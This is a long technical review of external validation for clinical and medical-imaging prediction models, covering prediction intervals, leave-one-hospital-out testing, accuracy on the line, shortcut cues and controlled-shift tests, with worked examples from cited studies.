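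These figures ignore sampling error within each hospital. If each AUROC has a standard error of 0.02, chance accounts for about a quarter of the observed variance, and the interval for the true AUROC at the sixth hospital narrows slightly, to between 0.74 and 0.97. A random-effects meta-analysis makes this correction.

Published prediction intervals can be very wide. For the Wang model, which predicts death in hospital from COVID-19, Van Calster and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.77 across 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, with a prediction interval of 0.63 to 0.87. The prediction interval for the ratio of observed to predicted deaths is 0.23 to 1.89. At the low end, the model predicts more than four times as many deaths as occur, and at the high end it predicts about half as many.

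Meta-analyses that combine different models produce wide prediction intervals too. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* reports an average AUROC of 0.913 across 34 reports, with a confidence interval of 0.887 to 0.933 and a prediction interval of 0.660 to 0.983. In *Risk prediction models for prolonged postoperative opioid use*, the average is 0.794, with a prediction interval of 0.512 (close to guessing) to 0.934. Differences between the models account for part of that width, so these intervals don't show how much any one model would vary.

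Van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models*, measured how much each model's AUROC varies between settings. They analysed 469 models for cardiovascular disease, which other researchers had validated externally 1,603 times. The standard deviation of a model's true AUROC between settings averaged 0.055. Even with a standard deviation of 0.05, a model with an average AUROC of 0.70 could have an AUROC anywhere from 0.60 to 0.80 in a new setting, however many times it had been validated before.

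Half of these models had two external validations or fewer, and results from two hospitals can agree by chance. Van Leeuwen and colleagues found that the usual methods grossly underestimate the uncertainty when there are fewer than five validations. They suggest starting with the variation typical of the whole registry and adjusting it as a model's own results come in. The typical variation may well be different for deep learning on images, but starting with a variation of 0.05 is more cautious than assuming none.

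### Leave-one-hospital-out testing

A team with data from several hospitals can measure this variation during development with leave-one-hospital-out testing, which holds out each hospital in turn. Collins and colleagues recommend this method, also known as internal-external cross-validation. Each round must repeat every step that will produce the final model, including the choice of settings and threshold. The team should then report ranking, calibration and errors for each held-out hospital, alongside the mean and the prediction interval.

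Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, checked how well this procedure predicts performance at a new source. They combined 103,438 heart recordings from five sources in China, the United States and Europe. They held out one source and used the other four to estimate how a model would perform on it. They made one estimate with ordinary cross-validation, which mixes the four sources and splits them at random, and another with a method that leaves out one of the four at a time. They then tested the model on the held-out source and repeated the process for each of the five. The table gives the average error of the estimated AUROC, with its standard deviation in brackets. A positive error means the estimate was too optimistic.

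| Model | Random split | Leave one source out |
|---|---|---|
| Residual network | +0.11 (0.11) | −0.01 (0.14) |
| Transformer network | +0.04 (0.03) | −0.03 (0.03) |
| Logistic regression | +0.05 (0.04) | 0.00 (0.04) |
| Boosted decision trees | +0.07 (0.03) | 0.00 (0.03) |

Random splitting was too optimistic for every model. Leaving out one source at a time was about right on average, but for the residual network the typical error on a single new source was still about 0.14. These standard deviations are imprecise because they are based on only five sources.

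In *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*, De Winkel, Maas and colleagues (2024) used the same approach to imitate 14 external validations with data from 11,931 patients in 14 studies. Their model predicts recovery after bleeding from a burst brain aneurysm. The internal AUROC was 0.77. The mean across the held-out studies was 0.74, but individual results ranged from 0.52 in one trial (95% interval 0.45 to 0.59) to 0.84 in a hospital registry (0.82 to 0.86).

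A team that had only the registry would have concluded that the model worked better on new patients than on its development data, while a team that had only the trial would have abandoned it. Applying the formula above to the 14 results gives a prediction interval of about 0.56 to 0.91 for a fifteenth study. This model is a regression with six clinical predictors, so results can vary this much even without deep learning or a hidden marker in an image.

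With very few hospitals, holding out each one in turn can show that performance varies but not by how much. In a worked example in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), accuracy is 93% when data from three centres are mixed, and 89%, 80% and 61% when each centre is held out. Pooling the held-out predictions gives 76.7%, which doesn't describe any of the three centres well. The prediction interval for accuracy at a fourth centre would run from about 6% to beyond 100%.

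The hospitals may also have too much in common. In *Pathogen prevalence, feature composition and cross-centre generalisability of machine learning diagnostic models*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict which of 21 pathogens a patient with a respiratory infection was carrying. The average AUROC fell from 0.770 on a random split to 0.684 when they held out each of seven hospitals in turn. They call this only "quasi-external" validation, since all seven are in the Chinese province of Sichuan and belong to the same surveillance programme. *Untapped potential of multicenter studies* cautions that leaving out each centre in turn doesn't guarantee that a model will work in care settings or populations that none of the centres represents.

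### Intensive care in four databases

In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues studied whether training deep learning models on data from several sources makes them more reliable on data from new sources. They used 311,400 intensive care stays from one Dutch, one Swiss and two American databases. One of the American databases, eICU, covers 208 hospitals. The models predicted death after the first 24 hours of a stay, and the onset of acute kidney injury or sepsis within the next six hours.

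On held-out patients from the training database, the AUROC was 0.84 to 0.87 for death, 0.82 to 0.87 for kidney injury and 0.75 to 0.82 for sepsis. The AUROC generally fell on the other databases, by as much as 0.20. The largest fall was for kidney injury, when a network trained on the Dutch data was tested on patients from eICU.

Training on three databases instead of one reduced the fall in performance on the fourth. These pooled networks usually did about as well as the best network trained on a single database. This helps because a team can't know in advance which single database will suit a new hospital best. But the pooled networks often overestimated risk, and pooling sometimes failed for kidney injury, with an AUROC of only 0.683 on the Swiss data.

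The researchers also tried five training methods designed to improve generalisation by encouraging a network to rely on patterns that hold at more than one source. None was consistently better than pooling the data. The table shows the AUROC for kidney injury with ordinary training and with two of these methods. VREx penalises differences in the network's error between the training databases, and GroupDRO gives most weight to the database where the network does worst.

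| Held-out database | Ordinary training | VREx | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 0.856 | 0.802 | 0.856 |
| Swiss | 0.683 | 0.754 | 0.686 |
| American (eICU) | 0.804 | 0.656 | 0.815 |
| American (MIMIC-IV) | 0.835 | 0.746 | 0.833 |

VREx gave the study's largest improvement, on the Swiss data, but made the network considerably worse on the other three databases. A team that tested it only in Switzerland would have thought it a success. GroupDRO was never significantly worse than ordinary training and was significantly better in two of 12 comparisons. The threshold for significance was a lenient 10%, so chance could easily have produced one of the two. Rockenschaub and colleagues acknowledge that three training databases may be too few for such methods to work.

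Rockenschaub and colleagues also show that a stable AUROC can hide a loss in performance. A sepsis network trained on eICU scored 0.749 on eICU and 0.769 on MIMIC-IV, but a network trained on MIMIC-IV scored 0.824 there. Sepsis was easier to predict in MIMIC-IV, so the imported network's score held up even though it was 0.055 below the local network's. They recommend training a local model for comparison when there are enough external data.

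### Identical training, different models

Two networks trained on the same data with the same code can behave differently at a new hospital. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training source. Which of these models the team gets may depend on the random seed, the number that determines the network's starting values and the order of the training cases.

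In a variant of the marker example, suppose the true sign and the printed marker each give the right answer in 80% of films at the hospital that supplied the training data, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the odds of disease are $(0.8/0.2) \times (0.2/0.8) = 1$ to 1, so a network scores 80% on the internal test whether it follows the sign or the marker. At a hospital where the marker is unrelated to disease, a network that follows the sign still scores 80%, but one that follows the marker scores 50%.

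To look for this effect in medical imaging, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the seed. The ten scored about the same on the internal test. Their results varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data, and chance was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007).

D'Amour and colleagues also trained networks to classify skin conditions and compared them across skin types. The networks differed by more than chance would predict only for skin type IV, a moderate brown on a six-step scale (p = 0.03). One such result among several skin types can easily be a coincidence, and this analysis was exploratory. The eye experiment is more convincing, although it tested only one new camera type. They also found similar instability in networks that predict kidney injury from hospital records.

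The random seed can change an individual patient's predicted risk even without any distribution shift. In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) trained a network 100 times on the same 500 simulated patients. Accuracy hardly changed, at 73.3% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but for patients whose true risk was between 40% and 50%, the predicted risk typically varied over a range of about 14 percentage points. A logistic regression fitted without random steps was just as accurate and gave each patient the same predicted risk every time.

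External results therefore apply to the trained network that was tested, not to the procedure that produced it. If the developer retrains the network for a new release, the old version's good results at five hospitals don't automatically carry over. A team can estimate how much retraining changes the results by training several copies with different seeds and testing them all on the external data. Large differences between the copies are a warning, but small ones are only mildly reassuring because every copy may have learned the same shortcut, as would happen in the original marker example.

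### When more hospitals are good evidence

Van Calster and colleagues describe a hypothetical model with good ranking and calibration at tens of locations, in a wide range of settings, on recent data and with little variation between locations. They call this "an important and reassuring finding", though it would not guarantee good performance at a new location. The mere possibility of failure somewhere is not a reason to reject a model, because by that standard no hospital could ever use one.

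How reassuring it is depends on the number of hospitals and on how researchers chose them. Suppose a team fixes a standard in advance, draws $n$ hospitals at random from those that might use the model, and finds that all of them meet it. With 95% confidence, the share of hospitals that would fail is then at most

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a model succeeds at all five hospitals where it is tested, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is still 45%. The bound is 26% after ten successes and 14% after 20, and ruling out a failure rate above 5% would take 59 successes in a row. Unlike the prediction interval, this calculation doesn't assume a bell curve. Four successes are compatible with failure at about half of all hospitals, which makes it less surprising that a group of prostate cancer networks could do well on four outside datasets and fail on a fifth.

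The hospitals used for testing are rarely a random sample. They usually collect good data and are willing to share them, and several may belong to one network or use the same scanners. Ten such hospitals can therefore provide much less evidence than ten independent ones. Adding a hospital that differs from the others in a way that future users will also differ is better than adding another similar one, even if its data are harder to obtain.

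Training on data from varied hospitals can also improve the model itself. Earlier researchers who divided eICU by region found that ordinary models already worked well across regions. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest this is because eICU covers 208 hospitals, so almost every hospital in the test data has a similar one in the training data. This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is correct, training on many hospitals protects a model well against ordinary differences between hospitals, but not against a change that is new to all of them.

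Some models hold up well. *Dual Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer Prognostication* (2025) describes a leave-one-centre-out test at eight Alzheimer's research centres with 1,945 patients. One part of the model ranks patients by survival time, and its C-index, the counterpart of AUROC for such rankings, ranged from 0.904 to 0.968 across the centres. The prediction interval for a ninth centre is about 0.88 to 1.00, which is good reason to expect a useful ranking at another research centre. There is less reason to expect one at a general clinic, which may see different patients and examine them differently.

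The result doesn't hold for every part of the model. The part that estimates the starting point of each patient's decline explained from 3% of the variation at one centre to 62% at another.

If a hospital group can test the finished model at all eight of its sites, with enough patients at each, it does not need to extrapolate between hospitals, and the prediction interval for a ninth hospital is irrelevant. The group would still have to repeat the tests as its patients, equipment and practices change.

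## When higher accuracy at home predicts higher accuracy elsewhere

Developers usually have to choose between candidate models before anyone has tested them at another hospital. The obvious choice is the model with the highest accuracy on the internal test, and there is good evidence for it. On many datasets, external accuracy rises with internal accuracy in a nearly straight line. This pattern, called accuracy on the line, doesn't remove the generalisation gap, but if it held everywhere, the most accurate model on the internal test would also be the most accurate elsewhere. It fails on some medical data, and even where it holds, the reason may be that the same shortcut works on both the internal and external data.

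### The evidence for the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mostly to classify images, to find out how internal and external accuracy are related. They tested each model on held-out data from its training source and on data from elsewhere, then fitted lines to the results. The table gives $R^2$ for some of these lines. An $R^2$ of 1 means that every model lies exactly on the line.

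| Training data | External data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | A later imitation of the same dataset | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| Large photographs (ImageNet) | A later imitation of the same dataset | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained networks | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
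| Wildlife cameras, networks trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

On the small photographs, methods as different as nearest-neighbour classifiers and modern deep networks fell on the same line relating accuracy at home to accuracy elsewhere. Training a network for longer, or on more data from the same source, changed both accuracies but kept the network on that line.

The line is straight only after a rescaling that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The rescaling uses $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Miller and colleagues show how the line can arise in a simple case with two classes, each a bell-shaped cloud of points. In the external data, the distance between the clouds changes by a factor $\alpha$, their spread changes by a factor $\gamma$, and their centres also move in a random direction. If there are many features, a linear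 classifier fitted to the home data then has, to a close approximation,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{external accuracy}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{internal accuracy})$$

With $\alpha/\gamma = 0.7$, a model with 95% accuracy at home has about 87.5% elsewhere, and one with 90% has about 81.5%. Both lose accuracy but keep their order. This result assumes that the random movement is unrelated to what the classifier has learned. A shortcut violates this assumption because the classifier relies on the feature that changes.

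A year earlier, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) had reported similar evidence. It compared domain generalisation methods, which are designed to produce models that work on data from new sources, with plain training, which minimises the average error on the pooled training data. Across seven datasets and under the same experimental conditions, carefully implemented plain training matched the best methods. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), the comparison showed that earlier gains had come largely from inconsistent evaluation. Rockenschaub and colleagues likewise found, in intensive care, that no special method consistently beat pooling the data.

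Benchmark scores have since risen considerably, but Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the rise to pretraining on huge web datasets. They consider it unclear whether domain generalization methods themselves have improved (*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*).

Taken together, the two older studies suggest making a model as accurate as possible at home and expecting it to be the best elsewhere too, but Miller and colleagues had already found a medical exception. It was in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from breast cancer patients at several hospitals, where the task is to decide whether an image contains tumour. Among models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. The variation remained after averaging each model over ten training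 runs, and strong random alterations of the training images reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Miller and colleagues also cite other researchers who found linear trends in MRI, so medical images are not always an exception.

### A line that a shortcut can produce

Models that exploit their training data most fully often do best on other datasets, which is puzzling if shortcuts are common. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many external datasets do not contain a change that would make the shortcut harmful. They call these datasets misspecified because researchers use them to measure resistance to shortcuts, which the datasets cannot do.

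According to the workshop paper *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a shift can reveal that a model relies on a shortcut only if the shortcut's link with the label reverses in the external data or becomes weak enough compared with the noise. Under these conditions, "accuracy on the line", the strong linear correlation between models' accuracy at home and their accuracy on external data, disappears.

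The invented hospitals with the printed marker show how weak "sufficiently weak" is. The true sign is right on 80% of films everywhere, and the marker agrees with the label on 90% of films at home. Imagine a series of models that differ only in what they do when the two cues disagree. Each follows the marker on a randomly chosen share $w$ of those films and the sign on the rest. If the marker agrees with the label on a share $q$ of films at another hospital, the accuracies are

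$$\text{home} = 0.80 + 0.10\,w \qquad\qquad \text{elsewhere} = 0.80 + (q - 0.80)\,w$$

| Share of disagreements in which the model follows the marker | Home ($q = 0.90$) | B ($q = 0.85$) | C ($q = 0.50$) | D ($q = 0.10$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 85% | 82.5% | 65% | 45% |
| 100% | 90% | 85% | 50% | 10% |

At B, the models lie on a perfect upward line, and those higher on the line rely more on the marker. The line slopes downward only if $q$ is below 0.80, the accuracy of the true sign. The marker's agreement therefore doesn't have to reverse to expose the problem, but the marker-only model would still score highest at a hospital where the agreement fell from 90% to 81%.

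In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) make the same general point, that a small shift may not cancel a shortcut's advantage. They use this kind of reasoning to reinterpret Nastl and Hardt's finding that models restricted to supposed causes of an outcome did worse on new data than models with every available feature. In three of Nastl and Hardt's datasets, on income, public health coverage and voting, many of the other features had nearly the same link to the outcome in each source, while some of the supposed causes changed most. In a simulation where the non-causal features' links to the outcome reversed, the model restricted to the cause did better.

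A medical model can also use features that don't cause the disease. Symptoms, for example, are effects of a disease, and Machlanski and colleagues note that ignoring them would discard important information. A feature is a problem if its link with the disease is likely to change, whether or not it is a cause.

Salaudeen and colleagues also audited widely used external datasets, and most showed accuracy on the line. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), these datasets came from two standard collections: the DomainBed suite that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built, and WILDS, which includes Camelyon17. For future tests, Salaudeen and colleagues recommend using natural interventions, which are events, such as a pandemic, that change the usual associations. On a smaller scale, a hospital that has just replaced its marked X-ray machine would be a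 good place to test the models in the example.

An upward line doesn't by itself show that a dataset is misspecified in this sense, because it also appears when there is no shortcut or when the models differ mainly in general ability. If all the models in the example ignored the marker and read the true sign with accuracies from 60% to 80%, they would form an upward line at every hospital, including D.

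Looking only for datasets where plain training fails can also mislead. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) treats such failure as a necessary property of a valid benchmark for shortcuts. This is sensible for comparing methods meant to resist shortcuts, but a collection chosen this way cannot show how often plain training fails in practice, because every dataset in it was selected for that failure.

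### Reversed rankings within one hospital

A defender of the line could reply that a cue which helps at most new hospitals is not really a shortcut. In Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, the answer is that a cue can help on average while harming the predictions for many of the patients. Their method, OODSelect, searches the external data for a group of cases on which the models' ranking is reversed. It works as follows:

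1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the home data and measure their internal accuracy.
2. Record which models classify each external case correctly.
3. Choose a group size $S$, and search for the $S$ external cases on which internal and external accuracy have the lowest correlation across models.
4. Measure that correlation again with models that played no part in the search.

In symbols, the third step looks for a group $G$ that solves

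$$\min_{G}\ \text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{home}},\ \text{acc}_{G}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |G| = S$$

where both accuracies are on the stretched scale. Trying every possible group would take far too long, so the program gives each case a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually. A correlation of 1 means that the models lie on an upward line, and −1 means that they lie on a downward one.

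Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from Stanford, NIH, Spain and Vietnam to distinguish films with any abnormal finding from films with none, then tested them on external films from Boston. The correlation between internal and external accuracy was 0.86 over all the Boston films, but −0.60 on a group of 55,000 (77%) of them. For several datasets, the table gives the largest group they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

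| External data | Cases | Models trained | Largest reversed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, Boston | 71,433 | 1,800 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Camelyon17 tissue, one hospital | 129,838 | 944 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Camelyon17 tissue, another hospital | 146,722 | 944 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Sketches of everyday objects | 3,929 | 2,804 | 250 (6%) |

Models can do worse on 77% of the films and still do better overall if they do much better on the rest. In an invented example, model A correctly classifies 80% of the films in the large group and 60% of the others, while model B correctly classifies 77% and 90%. Overall accuracy is 75.4% for model A and 80.0% for model B, because B's 30-point gain on the smaller group outweighs its 3-point loss on the larger one.

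Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an MIT News article about the study, reports that some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at the second. The published correlations support a more modest claim, because they concern films rather than patients, and a correlation of −0.60 describes a tendency with many exceptions. "Worst" also means that these models did worse than the others, perhaps by only a few points, not that they were wrong about 75% of patients. Even so, a team that looked only at the correlation of 0.86 would not have known that the order of the models was reversed for most of the films.

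The selected films are hard to describe as a group in clinical terms. Models with better overall results did worse on patients with pleural conditions (affecting the lining of the lungs) or an enlarged central chest cavity. The selected films also differed from the rest in patients' sex and race and in how often they showed medical devices. Almost the same share had no finding (39% in the group and 38% overall). The researchers had no comparable information about the tissue images, so they could not say what the selected ones had in common.

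### Hard and mislabelled cases

A program that searches tens of thousands of cases for a reversed ranking might find one by chance, or might just collect films that are difficult or mislabeled. Chance is easier to reject, because the researchers measured the final correlations on models not used in the search. The reversal was weaker but still present when the search and the final test used different families of network. Random groups of films kept the strong positive correlation of the full dataset.

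To test whether difficulty explained the result, Salaudeen and colleagues selected the films that the most models got wrong. On these, the correlation between internal and external accuracy was near zero and rarely negative. This suggests that OODSelect was not only collecting hard cases, since its groups should then have shown the same pattern. The search also found no more than 6% of the sketches, and it would have found more if it could reverse any ranking.

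Wrong labels are a more serious objection, because a better model should disagree with a wrong label more often. Suppose that a share $m$ of the films in a group have the wrong label, and that a model gives the truly correct answer on a share $a$ of films, whatever their label. Its measured accuracy is then

$$(1-m)\,a + m\,(1-a) = m + (1-2m)\,a$$

This falls as $a$ rises only if $m$ is greater than one half. That would require wrong labels on more than 27,500 of the 55,000 selected films, which is over 38% of all the Boston films. The Boston labels contain many errors, but an error rate that high is hard to believe for a simple choice between "finding" and "no finding".

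If the search also picks correctly labelled films on which better models have no advantage, fewer wrong labels than the calculation suggests could make the correlation negative. The control with the most misclassified films doesn't fully rule this out, because it uses a different selection of films.

The researchers also tested general models that match images with text, without training them on the home data. Among these models, higher accuracy at home went with higher accuracy on the selected chest films (correlation 0.94). If most of the films' labels were wrong, the better general models should have done worse on them too. The reversal therefore probably comes from something that networks learn from the home data, though this evidence is indirect. But some general models may just have chosen the more common answer more often, which would raise their accuracy on both sets of films.

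The most direct test would be to have radiologists re-read a random sample of the selected films without knowing the existing labels. They might also find that Boston's labels follow different rules. A network that had learned the home hospitals' rules very precisely would then lose accuracy in Boston without using any shortcut. The ranking would be misleading for a hospital choosing a model in either case, but the remedy would differ.

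### When training for longer makes a model worse elsewhere

Reversed rankings also occur over whole datasets. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) examined Camelyon17 in more detail than earlier studies had. They started with ten copies of one network, trained with different random seeds, and retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten rounds. For almost every copy, more rounds tended to raise accuracy slightly at the training hospitals and lower it at the new hospital.

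The pattern became much clearer when they trained 24 classifiers at a time on top of each network and penalised them for relying on the same features. As accuracy at home increased, accuracy at the new hospital rose and then fell. The marker example would produce this shape if a network first learned to read the true sign and then learned to follow the marker. At hospital C, its accuracy would rise to 80% during the first stage and fall to 50% during the second, while its accuracy at home rose throughout, reaching 90%.

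Teney and colleagues think earlier researchers missed such patterns because of the models they compared. When Teney's team kept only the networks trained for ten rounds and plotted all ten copies together, the downward trend disappeared. The networks all had similar accuracy at home but very different accuracy at the new hospital. Researchers who keep only the models with the highest accuracy at home discard the ones that would show a trade-off.

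They also found inverse correlations in four of five other datasets, including one of scientific abstracts from different years. They do not claim to know how common the pattern is. The trade-off is avoidable, because the best published methods for Camelyon17, which build in knowledge about the task, beat every model in the study both at home and at the new hospital.

Wrong labels in the training data can have a similar effect. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was linked to the label. They randomly corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that had memorised every corrupted label, higher accuracy at home went with lower accuracy elsewhere. With clean labels the correlation was positive, even though region and label were still linked. It was also positive, but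 weaker, among networks that had not memorised all the corrupted labels, for example because the researchers had stopped training early.

A network can't learn a wrong label from the true signs, so it has to use irrelevant details of the image. Sanyal and colleagues prove that the more irrelevant features a linear classifier relies on, the more likely it is that a shift in those features will turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In their simulations, when some labels were wrong, more training data raised accuracy at home but lowered it elsewhere.

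None of their data were medical, and a corruption rate of one half is far higher than most hospitals would expect. But medical training sets often contain some wrong labels, and large networks can memorise them. So a developer using labels mined from reports has a reason to save versions of the model from earlier in training and test those elsewhere too.

Yang and colleagues (2024) found that the medical imaging models with the smallest differences between patient groups at home were often not the fairest at other hospitals. A team that chooses a model for its fairness therefore needs to measure fairness again on external data.

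### Two networks that changed places

In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) give a simple example of the choice a developer faces. They trained two standard networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, on 191,027 chest X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert dataset and tested both on X-rays from Boston's MIMIC-CXR dataset. The table gives the AUROC, with 95% intervals in brackets.

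| Finding | Network | Stanford | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | DenseNet-121 | 0.935 (0.872–0.989) | 0.810 (0.763–0.852) |
| Collapsed lung | ResNet-50 | 0.914 (0.809–0.989) | 0.836 (0.795–0.875) |
| Fluid around the lungs | DenseNet-121 | 0.926 (0.889–0.959) | 0.853 (0.835–0.871) |
| Fluid around the lungs | ResNet-50 | 0.932 (0.897–0.963) | 0.855 (0.837–0.873) |

For a collapsed lung, DenseNet-121 did better at Stanford and ResNet-50 did better in Boston. For fluid around the lungs, the two were almost equal in both places. Zhang and colleagues conclude that internal AUROC doesn't predict robustness to a new hospital, but one reversal between two networks is weak support for such a general claim. The Stanford test had only 202 films, and the researchers had already used those films to choose when to stop training. The two networks' intervals overlap heavily at Stanford and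 also overlap in Boston, so chance could explain the reversal. The researchers also didn't report results for several random seeds, which would help to show whether the type of network made the difference.

Saliency maps suggest a possible mechanism. DenseNet-121 responded mainly to the upper right lung in 15 of the 18 collapsed lungs it detected with high confidence, and in all eight of its confident false alarms. Many collapsed lungs at Stanford may have resulted from inserting a catheter on the right side, so the network may have learned where a collapsed lung usually appears instead of what it looks like. This is plausible but untested, because nobody edited the films to see whether the network's output changed.

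A safer conclusion is that the Stanford test was too small to show which network was better. The difference of 0.021 in AUROC is much smaller than the uncertainty in either network's score, so a developer who picked DenseNet-121 because of it would have been choosing almost at random.

Other settings chosen at home can work badly elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues used the Stanford films to calibrate the networks with temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant. The networks had been underconfident at Stanford, so the adjustment made their probabilities more extreme. In Boston, the adjustment barely changed the overall calibration error but made both networks more confident in their wrong answers for both findings. For ResNet-50 and fluid around the lungs, average confidence in wrong answers rose from 0.721 to 0.764.

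### Choosing between models

Internal accuracy is still useful for rejecting weak models. A network with 70% accuracy on internal data has probably learned little that would help elsewhere, and the upward trends in Miller and colleagues' data are good evidence for preferring one with 90%. Internal accuracy is much less useful for choosing between networks with 94% and 95%. A sensible compromise is to keep every candidate whose internal accuracy is within a few points of the best, including versions from earlier in training, and compare them on external data.

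The external data must be able to distinguish candidates that use the cue from those that don't. If a cue-only model does nearly as well on the external films as at home, the comparison will probably favour candidates that use the cue, as at hospital B. The team should test all the candidates on the same films and report an interval for the difference between them. It should also compare them within groups of patients, since OODSelect found reversals that were not visible in the overall figures. Few teams could run OODSelect on new data, because it needs hundreds or thousands of trained models, but the groups it found in public datasets have been released.

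If a team uses a hospital's data to choose a model, it can no longer use those data to validate that model externally. The chosen model's score is partly luck, so the team needs data from another hospital, unused until the choice is final, to estimate how well the model will do. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a training method is incomplete without a rule for selecting the final model. A team can follow this principle by writing down its rule before it sees any external results. If it has no external data to spare for choosing a model, it can use leave-one-hospital-out testing within the training data.

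The rule also has to specify how to combine results from several hospitals. Stanford HAI warns that averaging across datasets can hide important variation, as it does in the marker example. With nine hospitals like B and one like C, the marker-only model has an average accuracy of 81.5%, against 80% for the model that uses the true sign. The marker-only model has the higher average as long as fewer than one hospital in seven resembles C, but its accuracy at those hospitals is no better than chance. A team that needs acceptable accuracy everywhere should therefore choose the model whose lowest accuracy at any hospital is highest, even though that model is ten points less accurate at home.

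## Testing with changes that are known and controlled

External data usually differ from the training data in several ways at once, so a controlled-shift test changes one known property and keeps the rest fixed. A researcher might darken every film in a test set, scan the same tissue on a second machine, or choose the test cases so that a suspected cue is no longer correlated with the disease.

### The same images before and after a change

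Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Augment like there's no tomorrow*, compare a model's score on a test set $X$ with its score on $f(X)$, a second test set made by applying a known change $f$ to every image in $X$. Both sets contain the same patients with the same labels, so $f$ must be the cause of any difference in score. For example, a model with an accuracy of 0.9 on $X$ and 0.5 after $f$ has inverted the colours is sensitive to colour inversion. Nobody can write down such a function for an external dataset, which makes it hard to explain why a model does well or badly there.

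Using the same images twice also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that, among $n$ images, the change turns $b$ correct answers into wrong ones and $c$ wrong answers into correct ones. The fall in accuracy and its standard error are

$$\text{fall} = \frac{b-c}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 films from different patients correctly, and 850 after the films are blurred. Blurring turned 70 correct answers wrong ($b=70$) and 20 wrong answers correct ($c=20$). Accuracy fell by 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 3.2 to 6.8. If the two accuracies had come from separate sets of 1,000 films, the interval would be about 2.1 to 7.9.

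The explanation covers everything $f$ does, including side effects. For example, a strong blur can erase the signs of disease, and then a radiologist would fail too. A fall in accuracy therefore counts against the model only if an expert can still read the changed images.

### Prostate networks that passed four tests and failed the fifth

Pohjonen and colleagues compared methods of augmentation, which randomly alters training images so that a network sees more variety. With each method, they trained five networks to recognise cancer in small tiles of prostate tissue from 30 patients at Helsinki University Hospital. Two of the methods, RandAugment and TrivialAugment, are general-purpose. RandAugment-HE is a version of RandAugment for tissue stained with haematoxylin and eosin, the usual purple and pink dyes. The team's own method, StrongAugment, draws on a longer list of alterations and applies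 two to five of them in a row to each image.

They then altered PESO, a Dutch collection of prostate images, with 15 transformations at increasing strengths, such as changes in brightness and hue, added noise and JPEG compression. In a separate test, they made each of the two dyes weaker or stronger. All four methods gave similar results on the original PESO images. On the altered images, networks trained with the three existing methods often deteriorated quickly, sometimes to the level of guessing, while the StrongAugment networks performed about as well as before. On images made twice as bright, StrongAugment's AUROC was 0.461 higher than TrivialAugment's. TrivialAugment had also varied brightness during training, over a slightly wider range, so including a change in training does not guarantee that a network learns to tolerate it.

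Ordinary external validation could easily have missed this fragility. Networks trained with RandAugment or RandAugment-HE did about as well as the StrongAugment networks on four other datasets, but their AUROC was only 0.6 to 0.7 on a fifth, Gleason2019 from Vancouver. A team without the Vancouver data would have reported success on every dataset. The other four were also less varied than four datasets from new, separate hospitals would be, because one came from the Helsinki hospital itself, a few years later, and two came from the same Dutch hospital. The researchers estimate that about 15% of the Vancouver labels are wrong, which lowers every network's score, but the StrongAugment networks still performed acceptably on the same labels.

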